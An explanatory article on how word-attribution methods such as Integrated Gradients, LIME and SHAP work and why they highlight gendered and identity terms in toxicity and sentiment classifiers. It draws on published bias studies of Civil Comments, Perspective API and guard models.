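# Wrongly Highlighted Gender Words in Explanations of Toxicity and Sentiment Classifiers

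## How classifiers score a text and how attribution methods highlight its words

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or otherwise toxic. A sentiment classifier scores how favourable or unfavourable a text is. Both return only numbers, so researchers and moderators look for the reasons behind a prediction with attribution methods, which score how much each word contributed to it. Software usually shows these scores as colour over the text, and a strongly coloured word is called a highlight.

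Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, tried four attribution methods on a classifier of misogynous tweets. The classifier labelled the sentence "You are a smart woman" misogynous, and one of the methods, SHAP, gave "woman" a score of 0.78, on a scale where the absolute values of a text's scores add up to one. The dark red highlight on "woman" depends on both the classifier and the method that divides up its score, and either can be at fault. Anyone who sees that single word highlighted, however, will probably conclude that the classifier reacts to the mere mention of women. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, conceded that they could think of no empirical test that tells a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

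### From a text to a score

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's embedding layer then turns each token into a list of numbers. Later layers mix these lists, so that the numbers for a word such as "smart" depend on the words around it, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) writes the text x as tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and the output f(x) as the probability of a class such as "toxic". A cut-off, commonly 0.5, turns the probability into a decision. Attanasio and colleagues tested a classifier that gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a 0.53 probability of being misogynous and therefore flagged it. With "David" in place of "Ann", the probability was 0.14, and the classifier did not flag the sentence.

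Sentiment classifiers are built the same way as toxicity classifiers but predict different classes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained a sentiment classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Developers rarely train such models from scratch. They usually start with a pre-trained model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. By learning to predict hidden words in a very large body of text, the model also learns grammar, word meanings and many social associations. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples labeled for the task.

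In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) built a typical classifier by adding a classification layer to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They trained the whole model for one pass over 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a dataset drawn from 50 news websites. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of 4,000 further comments, but only 316 of those were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 92 per cent of the time. Of the 314 comments the classifier flagged, 118 were harmless.

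Dhara and Sheth adjusted every layer. Developers can also freeze the pre-trained layers and train only the last one, so the embedding layer keeps whatever associations it gained in pre-training. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the standard way to adapt BERT.

Large language models can classify text without fine-tuning. Each prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) contains a toxicity policy and a text, and the model answers "toxic" or "not toxic", or gives a rating from 1 to 5. An attribution method can then explain the probability of the answer. A prompted model can be less accurate than a fine-tuned one. On Civil Comments texts that mention women or men, Wang and colleagues measured 88 per cent accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT and 80 per cent for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model that received instructions but no examples.

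Newer classifiers still mislabel harmless sentences, though the size of the problem depends on how it is measured. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM flagged 10.4 per cent of non-hateful statements about Black people as hateful, against at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. When the wording stayed the same and only the group changed, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the apparent difference between groups came from the particular sentences in the benchmark.

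### The baseline input and a toy classifier

Every attribution compares a classifier's score for a text with its score for a specific neutral text, called the baseline input. The claim that "woman" added 0.3 to a toxicity score is incomplete without a baseline, because it depends on what the score would have been otherwise.

A black image works well enough as a baseline for pictures. Text has no obvious equivalent, so practitioners use blanks, mask tokens (placeholders that stand for a hidden word) or a row of zeros in place of the embedding layer's output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zeros. They acknowledge that no actual text produces such an input, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zeros roughly represent unimportant words. They also advise developers to check that the baseline scores close to zero, because otherwise the attributions partly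 describe the baseline.

A toy classifier makes the methods easy to compare. Let its toxicity score be

f = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.2ab

where a is 1 if the text contains "woman" and 0 if it does not, and b does the same for "stupid". A text with neither word scores 0.1. "Woman" alone brings the score to 0.3, "stupid" alone to 0.6, and the two together to 1.0. The last term, 0.2ab, is an interaction: it counts only when both words are there. With a baseline of a = 0 and b = 0, there is a rise of 0.9 to explain, from 0.1 to 1.0.

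### Gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes very slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient to find the parts of an image that mattered for a class. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. In the toy classifier, the gradient for "woman" is 0.2 + 0.2b, which is 0.4 when "stupid" is present. The gradient for "stupid" is 0.5 + 0.2a, which is 0.7 when "woman" is present.

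A token enters the network as an embedding of hundreds of numbers, each with its own gradient, and an attribution method has to combine these gradients into one score. Wang and colleagues use either the mean or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The choice can determine whether a word is highlighted. If an embedding had just two numbers, with gradients of +0.3 and −0.3, the mean would be 0 and the norm about 0.42. The norm also drops the sign, so the colour no longer shows whether the word pushed the score up or down.

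A more serious problem with gradients is that they can be zero even for an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but it flattens out at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A method that uses only this gradient would attribute none of the change to x, although x is the only input. Similarly, when a toxicity classifier's score for a comment is already close to 0 or 1, a small change to any word may barely affect it.

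Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the input itself:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain the product of slope and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. In the toy classifier both inputs equal 1, so the scores stay at 0.4 and 0.7. Where the slope is zero, the product is also zero, so the flat-region problem remains.

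Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the actual text. In the toy classifier a and b both equal α along this path, and the arithmetic is short:

"woman": ∫₀¹ (0.2 + 0.2α) dα = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

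"stupid": ∫₀¹ (0.5 + 0.2α) dα = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

The two scores add up to 0.9, which is the rise from the baseline. This always happens with Integrated Gradients because it satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, but they needed up to 1,000 for a translation system. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 50, which would give "woman" 0.302 in the toy case. Completeness provides an easy check, because the steps were too coarse if the attributions add up to a total far from f(x) − f(x′).

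A method's name does not always identify its formula. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) test "Integrated Gradients" and "Integrated Gradients × Input" as separate methods, although the original Integrated Gradients formula already multiplies by the difference between input and baseline.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the difference:

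scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Without "woman" the toy text scores 0.6, so "woman" gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Without "stupid" it scores 0.3, so "stupid" gets 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

To score a text without a given word, some researchers delete the word, while *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) replaces it with a mask token. Sampling-and-Occlusion, one of the four methods in the misogyny study, also resamples the neighbouring words and averages the results, so that the score depends less on one exact phrasing.

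The tokenizer may split a word into pieces, so one word can have several scores. In one tweet that Attanasio and colleagues examined, the tokenizer split a slur in two. Erasing the first piece lowered the predicted probability of misogyny by 0.002, and erasing the second lowered it by 0.356. They report a separate score for each piece, whereas Wilming and colleagues add the scores of the pieces to get one score per word.

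The sign of an occlusion score depends on what the researcher measures. Li and colleagues measure the change in the log-probability of the correct label, so a negative score marks a word that made that label less likely. Their most negative example is "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", from an unfavourable review, which the classifier handled better without the word. Attanasio and colleagues explain the misogynous class whether or not it is correct, so a negative score marks a word that made that class less likely.

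LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many words at once. The procedure first makes a large number of damaged copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model g that predicts the classifier's scores from which words are left, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original. The fit minimises

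Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z is a damaged copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros for words present and missing, D is a distance between texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients of g are the attributions, and a limit K caps how many words may receive one.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, then used LIME to trace one of its predictions to words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

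But the user chooses σ and K, and both affect the explanation. The toy classifier has only four possible texts. If all four get equal weight and g has a constant term, LIME gives "woman" 0.3 and "stupid" 0.6. If σ is so small that the text with neither word gets almost no weight, the scores become 0.4 and 0.7. With K = 1, the explanation would leave out "woman".

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint profit among players. Suppose the words of a text arrive one at a time, and each word gets the change in score that its arrival brings. That change depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages over all orders of arrival:

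φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, M is the number of words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The toy text has two orders. If "woman" arrives first it adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and "stupid" then adds 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. If "stupid" arrives first it adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and "woman" then adds 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. So the averages are

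"woman": (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3

"stupid": (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word scores, only this rule has all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises or preserves that feature's contribution. The proof doesn't specify what f(S) should be when most of the words are missing. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction over some background data and replaces missing words with values from that data.

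*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two ways of filling the gaps left by removed words. One draws replacements without regard to the remaining words, while the other draws only replacements that fit them. The resulting scores agree in general only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. If "she" remains, for example, a later gap is much more likely to hold "her" than "his".

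The exact computation is also impractical for most texts, since 20 words already form more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, runs a regression like LIME's with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### Attention weights

BERT and its successors contain attention layers, in which each token draws information from the others in set proportions. For tokens i and j the proportion is

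weightᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ/√d)

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the layer computes from the tokens. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one for each token i, so they look like ready-made importance scores, and people have often coloured texts with them.

An attention weight has no sign and is not tied to a class, so it cannot show whether a word made a comment look toxic or harmless. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a token can also influence the output by routes other than attention. The toy formula f does not determine the attention weights either, because two networks could compute exactly the same f with quite different weights.

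There are also many attention weights to choose from, since the standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets each. For "You are a smart woman", Attanasio and colleagues found one set in the third layer that concentrated on "a", another in the same layer that did not, and a block of high weights around "smart" and "woman" in the tenth layer. They could not infer the classifier's bias from any of these patterns.

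### Why correct methods can disagree

On the toy text, occlusion gives 0.4 and 0.7, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give 0.3 and 0.6. The difference comes entirely from the interaction term. Removing either word eliminates the extra 0.2, so occlusion counts it in full for both words, and its attributions add up to 1.1 although the classifier's score rose by only 0.9. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values split the 0.2 evenly. Occlusion removes one word at a time and leaves the others in place, so it compares the full text with a different text for each word.

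The right number depends on the question. A moderator who wants to know whether the comment would have passed without "woman" needs the occlusion score. Removing the word lowers the comment's score to 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is still above a cut-off of 0.5, so it would not have passed. Subtracting the Shapley value would give 0.7, which is not the score of any actual text. The Shapley value is better for dividing up the total without counting anything twice.

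Interactions of this kind also occur in real classifiers. Attanasio and colleagues tested an Italian sentence that opens with a two-word swear phrase, and the classifier gave it a probability of misogyny of 0.03. Erasing only the first word raised the probability by 0.95, and erasing only the second raised it by 0.80. If the two effects simply added up, erasing both words would bring the probability to about 1.78, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

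Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree, though they agree on the toy classifier because its interaction is a product. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change in output to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

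Attribution scores also depend on which output number the method explains. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a probability cannot rise above 1, so redundant inputs have to share a fixed amount of contribution. In their example, one very strong input raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and gets a contribution of 0.5. If a second, equally strong input is present, each gets 0.25. A slur would therefore look half as important merely because the text contained another slur. Explaining the raw score, before it is converted into a probability, avoids this.

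Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements between methods to choices like these about the baseline, the path, how to perturb the text, or what it means for a word to be missing. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

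Dhara and Sheth saw the same thing on their comment classifier. SHAP tended to pick out a few blunt words, while Integrated Gradients spread its scores across many words. In one harmless comment, the top three words by Integrated Gradients were "away", "war" and "to". Dhara and Sheth chose their examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure how often it occurs.

Attribution methods can give widely different scores on a real classifier, as they do for "You are a smart woman". The first column of figures gives the percentage-point change in the probability of misogyny when Attanasio and colleagues erased each word.

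| Word | Change when erased | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Sampling-and-Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.1 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −47.6 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Erasing "woman" lowered the classifier's score by almost 48 points and no other word mattered, so the classifier depended on that word in this sentence. SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion give the same result, which is somewhat expected because they also work by removing words. The gradient marks "smart" nearly as strongly as "woman". Integrated Gradients gives "woman" a negative score, as if the word had made the sentence look less misogynous.

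*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the common view that gradient methods are more faithful than attention, meaning closer to what the model relied on, because they track the model's sensitivity directly. That view would have been poor guidance for this sentence. Attanasio and colleagues describe the Integrated Gradients result only as difficult to interpret.

The negative score for "woman" may partly reflect the baseline input. The five Integrated Gradients scores have a negative sum, so by completeness, the baseline must have scored as more misogynous than the sentence, provided the method followed the original formula with enough steps.

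### Where a highlighted gendered word can come from

"Woman" or "she" may be highlighted for any of four reasons, and Wilming and colleagues urge caution with sentiment and toxicity tools because the colour alone does not show which one applies. First, the classifier may be biased because it learned from data in which hate speech "frequently co-occurs with mentions of protected groups", as *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) puts it. Second, the word may be a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that the model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Third, the attribution method may have produced the highlight by itself. Dhaini and colleagues take this possibility seriously because they found gender gaps in explanation quality even for models trained only on unbiased data. Fourth, the word may be relevant to the task, as when a misogyny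 classifier must determine whether an insult targets a woman or a man.

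## How toxicity classifiers learn to react to identity terms

Training adjusts a classifier so that its scores match the labels of the training texts as closely as possible. Any word that helps predict the labels gains influence, whether or not it has anything to do with abuse. If "gay" appears in the training texts mostly as an insult, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. An accurate explanation of such a classifier would highlight "gay" even in a harmless comment.

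Researchers have found this effect repeatedly for words about sexual orientation, race and religion. There is less evidence on gendered words such as "woman", and the results are more mixed.

### Uneven counts in Wikipedia comments

The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained toxicity classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled each comment toxic or non-toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

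Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the share of comments with "gay" that are toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

The calculation also needs the overall share of toxic comments. In the test set, which came from the same source, it was 9.6 per cent. If the training data had the same share, the result is

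0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

So about 58 per cent of comments with "gay" would be toxic, six times the overall rate. The 3 per cent looks rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 48 to 68 per cent. Even so, a classifier that used only this word would be right about as often if it flagged the comment as if it passed it, whereas flagging an average comment would be wrong nine times out of ten.

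The same numbers may help explain why the problem is worst in short sentences. Only about 0.23 per cent of harmless comments would contain "gay", which makes the word about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. A simple classifier that treated each word as independent evidence would multiply the odds of toxicity by 13 whenever the word appeared. In a long comment, dozens of other words can bring the odds back down, but "I am a gay man" has only four other words, and none of them changes the odds much.

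The imbalance varied widely between terms. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation, again using 9.6 per cent, for other frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
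| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

The published list has no entry for "woman", "man" or any pronoun. The closest entry, "feminist", was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. The Wikipedia case therefore does little to explain the reaction to "she", though it explains the reaction to "gay" well.

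### The template test and the repair

An ordinary test set hides this bias because it has the same skewed counts as the training data. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms. Each template, such as the harmless "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" or the toxic "I hate all ___", keeps the same label whichever term fills the gap. Half of the resulting 77,000 sentences are toxic, and the identity term carries no information about the label.

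They then measured how much the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, varies from term to term:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate over all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate over sentences with term t. The sum is zero if the false positive rate is the same for every term. The sum depends on the cut-off, which was set where false positives and false negatives were equally frequent on ordinary comments.

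To repair the training data, they kept the existing comments and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They assumed that article text is harmless, and raters confirmed this for 99.5 per cent of a sample of 1,000. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they also matched the new passages by length, until texts containing each term were toxic about as often as comments in general. They trained a control classifier with 4,620 random article passages instead, to check that any improvement didn't come from having more data.

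The main accuracy measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The repair raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.960 on the templates and lowered it only from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary comments. The control classifier's AUC was slightly lower than the original classifier's on both. The repair also reduced the false positive equality difference from 74.13 to 52.94, while the control had 77.72.

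These sums are too large for one classifier, since each of the roughly 50 terms can contribute at most 1. Dixon and colleagues trained every version ten times, so the figures are presumably totals over ten runs. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and by a little over 10 afterwards. The repair reduced the unevenness, but more than two-thirds of it remained.

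### "You are a good woman"

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) found a similar problem with gendered words in classifiers trained on about 18,000 tweets, a third of which experts had labelled sexist. The people who built the dataset had searched Twitter for terms like "feminazi", so it contained many hostile tweets about women and few ordinary mentions of them. A classifier trained on it labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist.

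To measure the bias, Park and colleagues filled templates with gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", and with both offensive and harmless adjectives, producing 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in the gendered word. With two groups of equal size, the equality difference is the gap between their false positive rates, because each rate lies half the gap away from the average. One network, which scans for short phrases useful for classification, had a difference of 0.263, meaning it wrongly flagged one gender's harmless sentences about 26 percentage points more often than the other's. In all their experiments, the bias was against female terms. The network's AUC was 0.906 on held-out tweets but 0.635 on the templates.

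They trained the same network on a larger, more systematically sampled set of 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general. The gap shrank to about 2 points, and the AUC on the templates rose to 0.999. The architecture and the test were the same, so the difference must come from the data and labels. Part of it may be legitimate, because whether a sentence is about women is relevant to whether it is sexist but not to whether it is abusive, though this doesn't justify flagging "You are a good woman".

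Pre-trained word embeddings, which carry over associations from news articles or Wikipedia, often widened the gap. For a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, the gap was 14 points with random starting values and 25 or 28 with pre-trained ones. Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the sexist-tweet classifiers. They used embeddings from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes, added a copy of the training data with male and female words swapped, and trained on the larger dataset before fine-tuning on the sexist tweets. The results for the recurrent network were as follows.

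| Remedy | False positive gap (points) | AUC on tweets | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 0.887 | 0.633 |
| Debiased embeddings | 27.0 | 0.882 | 0.658 |
| Gender swap | 4.0 | 0.879 | 0.657 |
| Debiased embeddings and gender swap | 2.7 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| Larger dataset first | 18.1 | 0.874 | 0.761 |
| All three | 5.9 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Gender swapping accounted for most of the reduction in the gap, as expected, because it gives male and female words the same counts in both sexist and harmless tweets. Debiased embeddings alone did not help. The combination with the smallest gap still had a template AUC of only 0.667, so it treated men and women almost equally but was bad at telling insults from compliments for both. Only the larger dataset raised this AUC much, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on the original tweets.

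### Civil Comments and three comparisons of scores

Templates are artificial, and a list of terms misses phrases like "same-sex marriage". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released the Civil Comments dataset in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* to avoid both problems. Raters judged the toxicity of 1.8 million real comments and, for 450,000 of them, also recorded which identities the comment mentioned.

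Overall, 8 per cent of the comments were toxic. The share was 13.7 per cent among comments that mention women, 15.0 per cent for men, 21.3 per cent for transgender people and 28.4 per cent for homosexual people. A mention of women is therefore a weak sign of toxicity in this dataset, and slightly weaker than a mention of men. These differences could lead a classifier trained on the dataset to raise its score for mentions of either women or men, but they don't explain why it would do so only for women.

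Borkan and colleagues also replaced the equality difference with measures that need no cut-off. Each is an AUC over a different selection of comments:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless ones that do. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high.
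- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic ones that do. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss abuse of the group.

They applied these to two versions of the classifier behind Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. On template sentences with "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic sentences such as "I hate all homosexual people" from harmless sentences about the same group, but the word raised every score so much that harmless sentences containing it usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. The sixth version, which used Dixon and colleagues' repair, raised the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" to 0.91 and for "gay" from 0.57 to 0.84.

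"Female" and "male" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 in both versions, so this problem did not arise for them on simple sentences. A further measure, the average equality gap, picks up smaller shifts. For harmless texts it is

½ − P(background text scores higher than subgroup text)

In the sixth version, "gay" had a gap of 0.47, so a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97 per cent of the time. The gap was −0.13 for "female" and −0.25 for "male", so harmless sentences with these words tended to score lower than the others.

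Real comments revealed more bias than the templates. It was greatest for comments that mention Black, homosexual and Jewish people, and smallest for those that mention men, Christians and Asian people. The repair helped mainly with comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new text. Across comments of all lengths, Borkan and colleagues found much less change between the two versions.

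### Rebalancing Civil Comments in 2026

The pattern also appears in newer language models. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (May 2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments. The model's overall AUC was 0.940. Its BPSN AUC was 0.764 for comments about Black people, 0.780 for white people and 0.801 for gay and lesbian people, compared with 0.880 for women and 0.865 for men. At a cut-off of 0.5, the error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for comments about women than for comments with no identity mention, 5.1 points higher for comments about men and 19.9 points higher for comments about white people.

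The same paper also tested reweighting, which balances the training data without adding text. It weighted each comment by the inverse of its group's size, so that rare combinations, such as harmless comments about gay people, counted for more. The BPSN AUC rose for all eight identities, including from 0.880 to 0.940 for women. But the BNSP AUC for women fell from 0.954 to 0.852, which makes missed abuse more likely. The remaining false alarms also had higher scores. No harmless comment about gay or lesbian people scored above 0.9 before reweighting, but 6.4 per cent did afterwards. A site that automatically removes only the highest-scoring comments would have been better off with the original classifier.

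These methods require someone to decide in advance which groups to balance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. A language model writes small programs that each check whether a training text contains a particular pattern, and the software keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, to test whether the classifier's score depends on that pattern.

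In Civil Comments, the search found ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the dataset's eight labelled groups, all except male and female. The weak association in Borkan and colleagues' counts is a plausible reason for this gap. The gap doesn't prove that classifiers ignore gendered words, because the search keeps only the strongest patterns. Removing the patterns lowered the toxicity scores that both BERT and RoBERTa assigned, but the rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single one may be smaller than measured.

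Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to build balanced groups and retrained only BERT's last layer on them. Accuracy on the combination of identity and label that BERT classified worst rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent. Before retraining, RoBERTa scored lower than BERT on the first measure, at 55.7 per cent, despite its stronger pre-training.

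### False alarms from general models and guard models

Commercial moderation services have had the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, but women were not among the groups listed.

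Many platforms and developers now use large language models for this work, either general models with a suitable prompt or guard models trained specifically to detect unsafe content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran both kinds on the same test in September 2026. The models had to decide whether to flag each of about 200 texts, roughly half of them harmless, from each of seven existing benchmarks. The relevant benchmark here is ToxiGen, which contains both subtly hateful and harmless statements about social groups. Hu kept 100 statements that human raters had scored as clearly harmless and 100 scored as clearly toxic.

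| General model | False alarms, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen | False alarms, all seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 10% |

Most of the range from 1 to 94 per cent has little to do with identity. Llama flagged nearly everything, including 85 per cent of harmless texts across all seven benchmarks, while OLMo tended not to flag texts and missed 54 per cent of the harmful ones. Only Mistral had a false alarm rate on group statements far above its own average. One harmless statement that both Llama and Mistral flagged describes coming out to one's parents and contains no identity term, so these models must also react to the topic.

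The prompt also affects the results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false alarm rate fell from 97 to 33 per cent on another benchmark, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. All six models are small or mid-sized and well behind the best systems of late 2026.

Guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, which averaged 33 per cent over six of the benchmarks, including ToxiGen. The rate was 4 per cent for ShieldGemma, 5 per cent for Llama Guard 3, 13 per cent for WildGuard and 19 per cent for Aegis. But the two models with the lowest rates missed many harmful texts, 50 per cent for ShieldGemma and 35 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Hu gives no separate ToxiGen figures for the guard models and no breakdown by group, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether any of these models treats women differently from men.

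### Higher flag rates for text about women

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) does break its results down by gender. The audit tested three guard models and four pre-training filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Developers use pre-training filters to remove unwanted text before training a language model. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged by the three guard models and by one of the filters, the Shutterstock blocklist of sexual vocabulary.

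| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard | Shutterstock list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 | 47.3 |
| Women | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
| Non-binary people | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Cisgender people | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 48.5 |
| Transgender people | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 | 76.8 |

The rate is higher for women than for men in every column, by 11 to 14 points, and the gap between transgender and cisgender people is even larger. Stranisci and colleagues write that all three guard models flag non-binary people more often than men, but in their table two of the three flag non-binary people less often. The other three filters flagged men and women at nearly the same rates.

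The rates are high partly because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. More importantly, sentences about women and sentences about men differ in other ways. The Shutterstock list flags sentences only for containing a listed sexual term, yet it also has a 14-point gap. The sentences about women must therefore contain more sexual vocabulary, much of it perhaps from pornography and escort advertising. The guard models may be reacting to that vocabulary rather than to "woman" or "she", especially since MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with the list.

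Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those the guards flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages probably overstate the error rate for web text in general.

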